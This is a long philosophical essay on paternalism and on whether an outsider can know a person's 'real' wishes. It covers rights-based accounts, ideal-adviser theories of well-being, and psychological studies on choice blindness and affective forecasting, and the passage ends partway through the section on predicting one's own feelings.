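Some critics reject the view that paternalism is wrong because it is insulting or disrespectful. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, is more or less persuaded by them and returns to explaining the wrong in terms of rights. He proposes that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good. Others may help them only with their authorisation, which is often implicit.

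Groll's example is Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her from going to one. This violates her property rights, but Groll does not think that is the main problem. Suppose Fatima can only get there by taking Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her if his overriding aim is to protect her hearing and he does not care whether she welcomes his help. The right Rob infringes is not necessarily absolute, so he might sometimes be justified.

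This right seems to imply that people do wrong when they give presents or organise surprise parties. Groll replies that they normally assume they have permission, and that partners give each other a good deal of leeway to look after one another. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, is not convinced. In one of her examples, Amy buys her co-worker Sam a book for his birthday because he enjoys reading. Sam has not waived any right, and people do not usually waive such rights just by working together, but Amy clearly owes him no apology. But if Sam has said that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, and Amy buys him one hoping to convert him, Sheintul thinks Amy wrongs him by taking over a decision that is his.

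Sheintul concludes that if paternalism always infringes some right, it is a right against others taking over matters that are legitimately one's own, such as one's health, relationships and possessions. This right is easier to apply than Groll's, because the daughter knows who owns the house even though she may not know whether she is acting for her mother's sake or her own. But Sheintul's version requires us to decide which matters belong to whom, which can be difficult. She thinks Rob wrongs Fatima even when he hides his own keys, because Fatima's hearing is hers to risk, but Rob could reply that he is entitled to decide who drives his car.

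### If someone else really does know better

Philosophers have offered several reasons for giving people the last word about their own lives. If an outsider does know better, that weakens some of these reasons more than others.

| Ground | Why the person should decide | If an outsider knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | She is likely to know most about her own life | Fails in that case, though it may still support a general rule |
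| Sovereignty | Her life belongs to her | Survives |
| Taking over | The judgement was hers to make | Survives, if the matter really is hers |
| Non-alienation | Her choices usually express her deep commitments | May favour the outsider |
| Settling | Building a life around commitments is good for her | Survives in part, as a benefit to weigh |

In *On Liberty*, Mill gives the first reason for letting a stated wish settle the matter. He argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and cares most about how their life goes. Other people have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case. This is a good argument against letting a legislator overrule someone they have never met. It is weaker against a spouse, and weaker still against someone with relevant knowledge that the person lacks.

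Mill's argument can still support a rule of deferring to competent adults. People who wrongly believe they know better feel as confident as people who are right, so the rule may do more good than letting each doctor judge when to make an exception. Groll allows that the practice of giving patients authority might be justified by its benefits in this way, even though a doctor mustn't ask whether deferring to Bob will benefit him. But a rule justified this way would be hard to defend against someone who had proved a reliable judge. Mill also had a reason that does not depend on who knows more. He thought if a person has reasonable sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own.

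Feinberg's argument applies even if the person judges badly. In a passage Groll quotes, Feinberg says that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", so he must decide what to do with it "for better or worse". Begon reports that Feinberg did not think any interference with personal sovereignty was trivial, much as a country might object to foreign soldiers crossing its border by only a few yards. This makes the view secure but rigid. Many people who would never force a tube on Bob are content to make him wear a seatbelt, though Feinberg would not consider that interference trivial. A defender of the view must also define which part of a life is private, and someone who doubts that lives belong to people in this way will want a further argument.

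On Seana Shiffrin's account, which Groll quotes in full, paternalists do wrong by substituting their own judgement or agency for another person's, on matters legitimately under that person's control, because they regard their own as superior. Unlike most writers, she does not require them to be acting for the person's welfare. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) quotes her description of such conduct as both an intrusion and an insult.

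The charge of insult weakens if the outsider is right. Van Oosterum discusses an example Enoch borrowed from Jonathan Quong, in which a friend asks you for money and you are sure he will spend it in a way that harms him. Enoch sees nothing wrong with believing this if it is true, but it may be wrong to refuse the money on that basis when your friend asks what business it is of yours. The outsider can therefore still be accused of intruding, but only if the decision belonged to the friend. Groll illustrates this with ice hockey, where a substitute takes nothing that belonged to the player going off. Replacing one person's judgement with another's is likewise objectionable only if the first person's judgement had a claim to settle the matter.

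Cholbi adds that some paternalistic acts intrude more deeply than others, even when the benefit is the same. A friend who wants you to save money might insist that you not buy her birthday presents, or she might disable the adverts on your computer that tempt you to spend. Cholbi thinks the second interferes more with your ability to reason and choose. He also argues that we owe people deference even when they reason with less than full competence, so proving that someone reasons badly does not remove the objection to paternalism.

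Enoch's distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty helps explain why the question seems so difficult. If the daughter is right about the choir and the neighbours, non-alienation gives her a reason to obstruct the sale, but sovereignty still counts against obstructing it.

The importance of sovereignty is harder to explain when the choice does not serve the person's commitments. Enoch suggests that people need the power to permit and forbid things to shape their own lives. If a woman's consent made no difference to what others could do with her belongings, she would hardly be in charge of that part of her life. He adds that this power may keep some of its force even when using it does nothing for her autonomy. He concedes that this explanation is very close to what it is supposed to explain.

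Terlazzo (2015), in *Autonomy and Settling*, tries to base protection from paternalism on well-being instead of autonomy. On this view, people benefit from settling, which means treating some questions about how to live as closed so that they can build on the answers. These commitments become part of who someone is, even if she later gives them up. Having once been a Catholic, for example, matters more to a person's sense of self than having occasionally eaten kale. Terlazzo thinks the benefit of settling explains why adults have a protection from paternalism that children lack, and would explain it even if we doubted people's capacity for autonomy.

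An outsider who knows better would still have to count the harm of disrupting what a person has settled on, but he could conclude that the benefits were greater. In an individual case, then, this argument gives a wish considerable weight but does not make it final. Terlazzo also accepts that a religion is much more likely to be a commitment than a dislike of seatbelts is. And the argument does not clearly support the teacher's stated wish, since she may have settled on the move or on the life she already has.

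### Berlin's warning and Conly's reply

The daughter might say that she isn't overruling her mother, because her mother's real wish is to stay. Berlin warned against this reasoning in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). He argued that people who want to be their own masters tend to divide themselves into a "real" or rational self and a set of lower desires that need discipline. They may then identify the real self with something larger than any individual, such as a nation, church or class. Those who claim to speak for it can then coerce people in the name of those people's own freedom.

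Berlin accepted that it may sometimes be right to coerce someone for a good she cannot see. He objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion because she has unknowingly willed it. He called this a "monstrous impersonation" because it equates what she would choose if she were different with what she actually chooses. In Groll's terms, whoever makes this claim gives an inferred value the authority of an order. Bob's doctor, for example, could operate by force and say that she was obeying the real Bob, who wants to live.

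Mill's argument about the bridge has a similar form, but the rescuer can explain the danger seconds after stopping the traveller and find out whether he agrees. Berlin was worried about people who keep protesting after hearing everything, and whose protests are disregarded.

Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), defends coercive paternalism without relying on a hidden self. She draws on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that people often defeat their own goals by reasoning badly about how to achieve them. A smoker may want a long and healthy life but misjudge what cigarettes will do to her. Conly argues that a government ban on cigarettes would help her achieve her own aims. She does not think autonomy is valuable enough to rule out such coercion. Berlin's charge of impersonation does not apply to her, because she admits that coercion overrides people's choices.

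This argument is serious when the goal is clear, the mistake is common and there is good evidence about the remedy. It gives the daughter much less support. She and her mother disagree about what her mother's goal is, and they cannot resolve that with research on how people misjudge risk. The daughter is as prone to error as anyone, and wanting a particular answer puts her at a further disadvantage. Berlin's worry can also return when officials have to say what people's goals are. Some smokers would rather smoke than live longer, and officials who defended a ban as serving those smokers' aims would have to ignore what the smokers say their aims are.

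### Should the wish just be weighed?

Van Oosterum goes further and rejects the idea that a person's wish can rule out considering their good. He adapts a case of Arneson's about Tom, a young man who wants to kill himself after a disappointment, such as losing a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. Tom is competent and not mentally ill, he knows he will probably change his mind, and he refuses when his friends ask him to consider his own well-being. Van Oosterum believes it would be right to stop him.

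If Tom's refusal excludes his own good from consideration, then no amount of good to him can justify stopping him. If a large enough amount can, van Oosterum argues, then we were weighing the refusal against his good, and talk of exclusion adds nothing. Defenders of exclusion might say that a wish excludes only some considerations, such as harms below a certain level. Van Oosterum considers several ways of drawing that line and finds them all arbitrary or implausible.

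He would rather treat a person's well-being as always a reason to interfere and their autonomy as a reason not to. The strength of each reason depends on other facts, including how much the person stands to lose, how much the choice matters to them and perhaps how close they are to whoever would interfere. Tom could lose the rest of a good life over a choice that means little even to him, so his friends should stop him. In most cases the reasons against interfering are stronger, so paternalism is usually wrong.

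This proposal might also lead the doctor to operate on Bob by force, since he too could lose his life and his reason for refusing the tube is not impressive. The high stakes would strengthen her case, and the thin reasoning behind his choice would weaken his. Van Oosterum could reply that cutting into an unwilling patient is much worse than restraining Tom, and that choices about one's own body deserve special weight. That may give the right answer, but Bob's protection from forced surgery would depend on how much the doctor thought his choice was worth.

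Enoch raised a related worry with van Oosterum, that someone who balances the reasons has already made the decision her business. Van Oosterum replies that some exercises of autonomy are more valuable than others, and that interference seems less intrusive when the exercise has little value. He thinks a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons has a strong claim to be left alone. This view protects patients whose reasons others can recognise as important, but gives much less protection to a patient like Bob, who just doesn't fancy the operation.

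Exclusion may also be more flexible than the dilemma allows. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch, you aren't free to weigh the promise against the pleasure of staying at home, but you may break it to help someone who has been hit by a car. We can know this without knowing exactly how serious an emergency has to be. Similarly, a competent adult's decision might exclude ordinary gains to her welfare and still give way in a few extreme cases. It would then differ from a reason that simply has great weight, because ordinary gains, however many, could not add up to a reason for overruling her.

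The size of the loss cannot be the only thing that makes a case extreme, since Bob and Tom would both die. Tom expects to disown his choice before long, and his friends could stop him by keeping him company for a night. Bob, however, doesn't expect to change his mind, and his doctor would have to operate on him against his will. The teacher stands to lose far less than either man. She may be lonely by the sea and lose money if she moves back, but people are entitled to take risks of that size with their own houses. So even if her daughter is right about the choir, she should treat her mother's decision to sell as final.

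### Signs that a wish is being weighed

When people weigh a wish they should obey, they often talk as though they were granting a request. A son says the family has decided to let his father keep driving, or a doctor says that on balance she is happy to go along with a refusal. But people also talk like this out of politeness, so it helps to ask whether they would have overruled the person if the benefits had been greater. A doctor who would operate despite a refusal if surgery would add ten years to the patient's life, but not if it would add one, is weighing the refusal.

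Another sign is that the wish counts only if the reasons for it are good. A doctor may ask Bob why he is refusing the operation, either to check that he understands it or to try to persuade him. But if he understands it and still refuses, she has no right to require a better argument before she accepts his refusal. Eleanor makes this mistake if she dismisses her employees' votes because they could not explain them well.

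How people respond to a wish they disagree with can also show whether they respect the person's right to decide. A hospital that questions patients' capacity only when they refuse treatment may be respecting their agreement with its doctors more than their decisions. The daughter could ask herself when she last thought her mother was making a mistake and helped her anyway.

Sometimes people avoid a refusal by never giving the other person a chance to refuse. Sabina never asks Ernest about his debts, and a doctor might not mention an operation that she thinks a patient would foolishly choose. Cholbi counts withholding information for someone's benefit as paternalism, even though the person can still reason as before. The daughter would be doing something similar if she withheld the estate agent's messages.

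The opposite mistake is to treat every stated wish as an order. Carl's surrogate makes this mistake if she hears him refuse and never asks what would be good for him. People also say they want things when they are only trying out an idea, and the teacher, who has been talking about the coast for years, may be doing this. Her daughter can ask whether she has decided to sell. If she is still thinking about it, she may be glad to hear what her daughter has noticed.

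## Deciding which of a person's attitudes to infer

If the teacher says she is still making up her mind, her daughter can tell her about the choir and the postponed appointments, but the daughter should first work out what she thinks they show. "You don't really want to go" could mean that her mother is acting like someone who is staying, that she ranks staying above going, that she would rank staying higher if she knew more about life on the coast, or that a much wiser version of her would want her to stay. The postponed appointments are good evidence that her mother is putting off the move, but very weak evidence of what a wiser version of her would want.

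### Four answers at lunch

Grill imagines a vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake in a cafeteria. Suppose she meant to take the cheese wrap but doesn't know the cheese contains rennet from calves' stomachs. She would avoid it if she knew. If a colleague wants her to have the lunch she "really" wants, the wrap he hands her depends on which of her attitudes he follows.

| What he goes by | In this case | Lunch |
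|---|---|---|
| Her choice | The wrap she has picked up | Beef |
| Her actual preference | The wrap she ranks highest, given what she now believes | Cheese |
| Her informed preference | The wrap she would rank highest if she knew about the rennet | Hummus |
| An ideal adviser's wish | What a version of her who knew everything about herself and the lives open to her would want her to want | Hard to say |

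The colleague can see what she has picked up, she has told him that she is a vegetarian, and he has read the label on the cheese. If he tells her what is in either wrap, he can watch her put it back. He can't observe what the ideal adviser wants in this way. The adviser has tried every diet, and might want the vegetarian to give up cheese altogether, or to stop worrying and enjoy the beef. If the colleague claims to know which, he can't confirm it by telling the vegetarian anything over lunch.

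### Respecting both choices and preferences

On Grill's pluralist view, choices and actual preferences both deserve respect, and preferences that are informed and coherent deserve more of it. By respect he means treating a person's will as a reason for action, whereas care is directed at her well-being. He rejects "respect monism", which he thinks many writers assume and which holds that only one aspect of the will deserves respect, either choices or some kind of preference.

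He argues that choices deserve respect because what we do is part of who we are, even when we do it by mistake. If you break a vase that you couldn't have seen, you are not to blame, but perhaps you should still pick up the pieces and sympathise with the owner. To show that a choice matters in itself, he describes a case where nothing else is at stake. Someone takes the left one of two hummus wraps, although she doesn't mind which she has, and you swap it for the other. You have been disrespectful even though she loses nothing.

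The vegetarian's colleague has the same reason to leave her beef wrap alone, but he has stronger reasons to interfere, because otherwise she will either be disgusted when she bites into it or waste time and money replacing it. Grill still thinks it would be somewhat disrespectful to swap the wrap on her tray for a hummus one. The obvious response is therefore to tell her, so that she can correct the mistake herself.

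To show that preferences also matter in themselves, Grill describes a woman who comes on a hike without outdoor clothes. Her friends have two spare jackets, one trendy and one windproof, and know that she always prefers the trendy kind, even on a hike. She regards the decision as theirs, so she makes no choice. The trendy jacket won't improve her well-being, but Grill thinks her friends still have some reason to lend it to her. One might object that wearing clothes you like contributes a little to well-being, in which case the example doesn't separate respect from care as cleanly as he wants.

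A single choice can also reflect several preferences. In another of Grill's examples, a woman orders a salad although she would enjoy steak more, perhaps because she cares about animals or her health. If you order for her as her proxy, you should presumably order the salad. If you are treating her to dinner and she has left the arrangements to you, Grill thinks the steak might be more respectful. But if you told her that she "really" wanted steak, you would confuse what she enjoys with what she prefers when she takes everything into account.

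### When a person's preferences conflict

Suppose someone would pay $7 to keep a cake rather than not keep it, and $5 to eat it rather than not eat it, but she can't do both. Grill measures the intensity of a preference by what a person would sacrifice to satisfy it, so he subtracts $5 from $7 and concludes that her preferences together favour keeping the cake, with an intensity of $2.

Grill applies the same method to Mill's bridge. The man prefers crossing to staying, but falling would frustrate his preference for staying alive and many others that depend on it. Grill thinks the total will almost certainly favour stopping him, even if he has heard a warning and decided to cross anyway. This conclusion is much less convincing if the man has been warned. On Grill's definition, a preference already takes everything into account, so if the man has weighed the danger and still prefers to cross,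 adding his reasons for living as a case against crossing counts them twice. Grill replies that people often fail to combine their preferences coherently. That may be true of this man, but the rescuer needs evidence of it besides his decision to cross.

Grill thinks adding up preferences gives the wrong answer about a more desperate man, who believes he can save his family from death or ruin only by crossing the unsafe bridge. In fact, crossing wouldn't save them. He cares about his family more than his own life, so his actual preferences favour letting him cross, but it seems callous to let him risk his life for nothing.

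Grill deals with this case by giving extra weight to what he calls true preferences. Of the actual preferences that the helper's action would affect, these are the ones that could all be satisfied together in the world as it is. If some of the affected preferences conflict, we remove as few as possible, starting with the weakest. The rest keep their full strength, so the preference for keeping the cake would count for $7, not $2. The desperate man's preference for saving his family is removed because nothing can satisfy it. His preference for staying alive remains and counts in favour of stopping him.

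This filter never adds a preference, which makes it more cautious than asking what someone would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a person who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want to. She might have an informed preference for pineapple, but she has no true preference for it in Grill's sense. Grill designs the filter this way because full information could change someone so much that we would no longer be respecting the person she is now. But the filter lets some mistakes through. A man who prefers to stay indoors because he imagines there is a storm can have a true preference for staying in, since he can satisfy it.

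The rescuer also has to describe the desperate man's preference correctly, and the man's running towards the bridge could fit more than one description. If he wants to save his family, nothing can satisfy that wish. But he may also prefer dying in the attempt to living with the knowledge that he stayed behind. He can satisfy that preference, and the rescuer frustrates it by holding him back. If there is a small chance of success, he may prefer taking it to being safe, and that preference would pass the filter too.

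Grill doubts there is a principled formula for balancing choices, actual preferences and true preferences. He gives a choice more weight if it is central to the person's life plan, and a preference more weight if it is intense. A strong actual preference can therefore outweigh a weak true one. Because he treats choices and preferences all as reasons to weigh, his view is most useful where a person's wish does not already settle the matter.

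### Sugden's defence of choice

Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, disputes the idea that incoherent preferences make some paternalism inevitable. Irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, can change what people prefer, so some writers infer that someone has to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences should count. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose arranging options so that people choose what makes them better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden complains that they offer little explanation of how to define those judgements or how the person arranging the options could discover them.

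Suppose diners take the cake when it comes first on the counter and the fruit when the fruit comes first. A canteen manager who says they really prefer fruit is assuming that the fruit-first arrangement reveals their preference, but their behaviour gives her no reason to choose that arrangement over the other. Grill reports that Sugden would have public policy respect people's choices whether or not they match any coherent preference. Grill also quotes Sugden as saying that, for most people most of the time, it is "more natural and more sensible" to identify with the self that acts than with the self that makes plans.

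Grill replies that a person has to reflect to identify with her choices, so Sugden relies on the reflective self he wanted to leave out. Sugden could say that this self endorses all of its choices and none of its unexpressed preferences. Grill sees no reason why it would, since anyone who reflects knows that many of her choices are mistakes.

This reply shows that people have a reflective side, but not that its preferences are stable enough for others to act on. Sugden's view is persuasive about the diners because they haven't missed any fact. It is less persuasive about the vegetarian, who would put the beef wrap back as soon as she read the label. If someone's choices vary with the circumstances and nothing she could learn would settle them, an outsider has little basis for saying which choice shows what she really wants.

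### The ideal adviser

Some philosophers use informed preferences to explain what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces how this idea developed. The simplest version is that something is good for you if you desire it. But you might desire a drug because you don't know its long-term effects, so the next version counts only what you would desire if you had the relevant information. Information is no use if you can't understand it, and you may not know what a life is like until you have lived it. A more demanding version therefore counts only what you would desire if you could understand everything, had experienced every life open to you, and chose means to your ends rationally.

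This imaginary person may be so different from you that what she wants for herself is no guide to what is good for you. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire to work on a hard mathematical problem has little to do with what a good life is for the labourer. The informed self may also not want things that you need. A post that crazy88 co-wrote on the forum LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and so has no desire to.

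Peter Railton avoids these problems by asking the informed self for advice. *Moral Realism* (1986), as quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), imagines giving a person, A, full knowledge of himself and his circumstances and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. We then ask the resulting person, A+, what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. A+ has no reason to look up the film times himself, but he can want A to do it.

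Railton is defining a person's good, not giving others a way to find it. Rosati (1995), who calls theories like his "Ideal Advisor" accounts, points out that they would provide a standard for comparing lives even if we could never use it to make a choice. A relative who says what A+ would want is therefore guessing, because nobody can consult A+.

### Objections to the adviser

Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach is unworkable. According to crazy88 and a co-author, one of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time. Idealising her at thirty and at sixty may produce two advisers who disagree, and it seems arbitrary to prefer either. He also argues that some lives can be judged only from experience, but that living one can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. A woman who has spent forty years in business,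 for example, can't then find out what it is like to enter a convent at eighteen.

Sobel considers an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each one before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life alongside all the others may be very different from living it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Even if it didn't, the adviser, having known a far better life, might conclude that her limited actual self would be better off dead.

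*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Norlin, 1995) presents a related objection from Rosati. You can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness, you would normally have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin comments that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties.

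Defenders can also drop the claim that the adviser must rank every pair of lives. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's paper, one reader compares a person's good with baldness, which has borderline cases. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the daughter. A version of her mother who had spent another ten years in the choir might tell her to stay, and one who had spent ten years by the sea might tell her to go. If the daughter imagines only the first version, her choice of adviser determines the answer.

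Even if there were a single adviser, the actual person might not care what that adviser wanted. Norlin summarizes Rosati's example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how uncomfortable this makes them, and the woman may lack that empathy. She may then care no more about her adviser's wish that she would stop than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-lover. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* responds to another of Rosati's arguments by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. That would help here if the woman wished she were kinder, but not if she is happy as she is.

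Shemmer adds that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, his wish reflects his own goals, not what is good for the neighbour. The adviser's goals can likewise differ from the actual person's. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer proposes that, at a minimum, someone the actual person reasonably trusts must be able to see why the actual person should follow the advice. He argues that advice that doesn't meet this condition becomes "an imposition".

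Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require complete information. Rosati might accept a theory based on what a person is capable of knowing, and she refers to ordinary conditions in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. The daughter can help bring about those conditions by waiting until her mother is less upset, finding out what a flat on the coast would cost, and suggesting renting one for the winter.

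### Helping people by their own values

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius is interested in how to make people's lives better without first describing an ideal life. In *Books & Papers*, she summarises a theory on which a person's life goes better the more they succeed by the standards of what they care about. In *Helping Friends* (Practical Ethics, 2014), Tiberius tells helpers to attend to what people value now and to how they could come to have values that are more sustainable, achievable and emotionally fitting, and that they would endorse on reflection. She also tells helpers to consider how well they understand the person, whether they can help without being bossy, and other aspects of their own position, so different people may be able to help the same friend in different ways.

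How well someone succeeds by her own values depends partly on what she counts as success. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius explains that these standards vary between people and can shift over time. A friend can often help someone adapt her standards without asking her to give up the value. The teacher, for example, may want to honour the plans she made with her late husband and assume that this means selling the house. Instead of telling her to stop living by his plans, her daughter could ask whether spending every summer on the coast would honour them too.

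The daughter can discuss this with her mother, whereas she can't discuss anything with an ideal adviser. But it also lets her consider what her mother could come to value, and she may have firm ideas about that. Fabian (2023), in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, reports that for Tiberius the values that matter are "appropriate" ones, which suit a person's emotions, motivation and thinking. A daughter who finds the coast gloomy could easily conclude that it wouldn't suit her mother's emotions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* notes that, under any theory of well-being, a helper still has to know enough about a friend and handle the friend's errors about what is good for her.

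### How the helper's values get in

A helper who considered only facts and a person's existing values would be little use to some people. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, discusses Quoyle, from E. Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*. His wife steals from him, abuses him and goes away for weeks with other men. She doesn't hide this, so he has the facts, but he adores her and keeps hoping she will change. Celie, in Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, has a violent husband who has told her for years that she is stupid and ugly. She has come to believe him, and she judges her life by what a stupid and ugly person can expect.

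Hawkins argues that such cases partly require correcting how people evaluate themselves and their lives. It is hard to correct those evaluations while still treating them as the authority on what is good for the person. Most readers will think that Celie should leave her husband, and they are surely right. But a colleague who considers vegetarianism sentimental could use the same reasoning to decide that the vegetarian would enjoy the beef if she had a healthier attitude to food. He would be replacing her values with his own while claiming to correct hers.

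Enoch has raised a similar suspicion about philosophers who idealise desires. We change a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the flat battery wouldn't matter. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we should improve them first, unless we already have an idea of the right answer. Sobel replies that the purpose is to give her an accurate idea of what each option would be like, much as a taster cleanses her palate between flavours of ice cream. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose an ideal person whose wishes are so hard to know.

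That is a good defence of philosophers, who have to state a general theory and accept what follows from it. It doesn't protect someone whose relative claims to know what her ideal self would want. Because this is hard to know, nobody can prove the relative wrong, which makes it easier for him to give an answer that suits him. He may not notice he is doing this, because people tend to project their own values onto others.

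Even Grill's cautious filter depends on what the helper believes. Grill considers an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs surgery with a blood transfusion. Many Witnesses expect to live forever in a paradise on earth, and Grill thinks nothing can satisfy a preference for that. Once he removes it, the preference for recovery may outweigh the preference against blood. He concludes that there is some reason to give the transfusion, even against the patient's choice, although her choice and actual preferences still count. But a surgeon who shared her faith would not remove the preference for paradise, and could reach the opposite conclusion by the same method.

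A helper can check himself by naming the fact that he thinks would change the person's mind. The vegetarian's colleague can tell her about the rennet. But if he can say only that she would eat the beef if she cared less about animals, he is probably recommending his own values. It is also suspicious if every improvement he imagines brings her closer to agreeing with him. The daughter could ask whether her mother, if better informed, might want to move even further away, or leave the choir for reasons unrelated to the sea.

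Sobel notes that experts can run tests like his ice-cream test without anyone knowing which answer the designer wants, and this suggests another check. The daughter could describe her mother's week to someone who doesn't know which answer she hopes for, and ask what that person would infer. She would have to mention how often her mother talks about the sea as well as how often her mother puts off the estate agent.

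## Checking who knows the person's values better

Suppose the daughter concludes that her mother values staying more than going, but her mother says the opposite. Psychologists have found many ways in which people misjudge themselves, but people also misjudge each other. The research on self-misjudgment therefore isn't enough reason for the daughter to discount what her mother says. She also has to ask which of them is less likely to be wrong.

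### Comparing two error rates

Suppose mothers are right about such questions 80% of the time and daughters 70%, each question has only two possible answers, and a mother's mistakes are unrelated to her daughter's. Only the daughter is right in 14% of cases (0.7 × 0.2), and only the mother in 24% (0.8 × 0.3), so when they disagree, the daughter is right about 37% of the time. If she found research that lowered her mother's figure to 70%, she would be right in half of their disagreements, and would still have no reason to prefer her own view. On these assumptions, when two people disagree, the one with the better record is more likely to be right, even if both records are poor.

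An outsider may also know a fact that makes general records irrelevant, as the friend who had read the menu did. The daughter knows no such fact, so her case depends on how well she reads her mother.

It also depends on what her mother is thought to be wrong about. People can be mistaken about why they chose something, how they will feel, what they are like or what they value. Most experiments on self-knowledge concern the first three.

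### Explaining one's own choices

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, the total was no more than 26%.

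Many participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some of these reasons could not have explained the original choice, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde. Independent raters found the reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as those people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness".

A computerised version in Singapore produced a similar result. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. They also came to prefer the faces they were told they had chosen, but this preference lasted only minutes and was gone when the researchers tested them again days or weeks later.

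These experiments concern quick preferences between strangers' faces and the reasons people give for them, but a later experiment comes closer to values. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles and half rated statements about current controversies. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be allowed to.

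When participants read these statements aloud and explained their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed opinion, and many argued coherently for it. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals or claimed, after the experimenter revealed the trick, to have noticed them. They were more likely to catch a reversal if they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest.

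This is good evidence that a single survey answer can be a poor guide to someone's moral views, but weaker evidence about a wish they have repeated for years. The teacher has talked about the coast for so long that she would surely notice if an estate agent wrote to her that she had decided to stay.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants notice when their chosen picture is swapped but don't mention it. They tested 64 people, 41 with colour photographs and 23 with black-and-white faces, and swapped the chosen picture in 8 of 30 trials. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials even when they didn't complain. Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pictures. Those who had kept quiet often said they thought they had pressed the wrong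 key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

In one half of the experiment, which used colour photographs, participants could later identify 115 of the 138 swaps they had let pass, but in the other half, which used faces and was closer to the original experiment, they could identify only 20 of 68. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, though they think some people probably notice those and keep quiet too. Hall and colleagues had tried to prevent such silence by giving participants several chances to admit to a suspicion.

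Under either interpretation, we should be cautious about the reasons people give. Participants either failed to notice and invented reasons without knowing it, or noticed and went along with a false account of themselves rather than challenge the experimenter. The daughter should keep the second possibility in mind, because her mother might agree that the sea was always Dad's dream just to avoid an argument.

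None of these experiments shows that outsiders know a person's values better than she does. The experimenter knew which face the participant had chosen only because he had watched her point at it. A relative can have a similar advantage if he kept a letter or remembers a promise that the person has forgotten. He can then show her the letter, which is better evidence than his theory about her.

### Predicting one's own feelings

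The teacher may also be wrong about how happy she would be by the sea. In *Immune Neglect*, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked university lecturers to predict how happy they would be in the years after learning whether they had been given a permanent post. The lecturers expected a refusal to make them much less happy for several years. But among people who had already been through the decision, those recently turned down were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The study compared different groups of people, so it doesn't show how far any one lecturer was wrong.

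Other experiments compare how people predict they will feel with how they later feel. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports two studies, of 42 and 96 people, in which participants made an offer to someone else and predicted how they would feel if it was accepted. They were right that acceptance would please them, but they overestimated how much. In the smaller study, they predicted an average happiness of 7.05 and reported 6.35 when the offer was accepted. In the larger one, they predicted 6.94 and reported 6.34.

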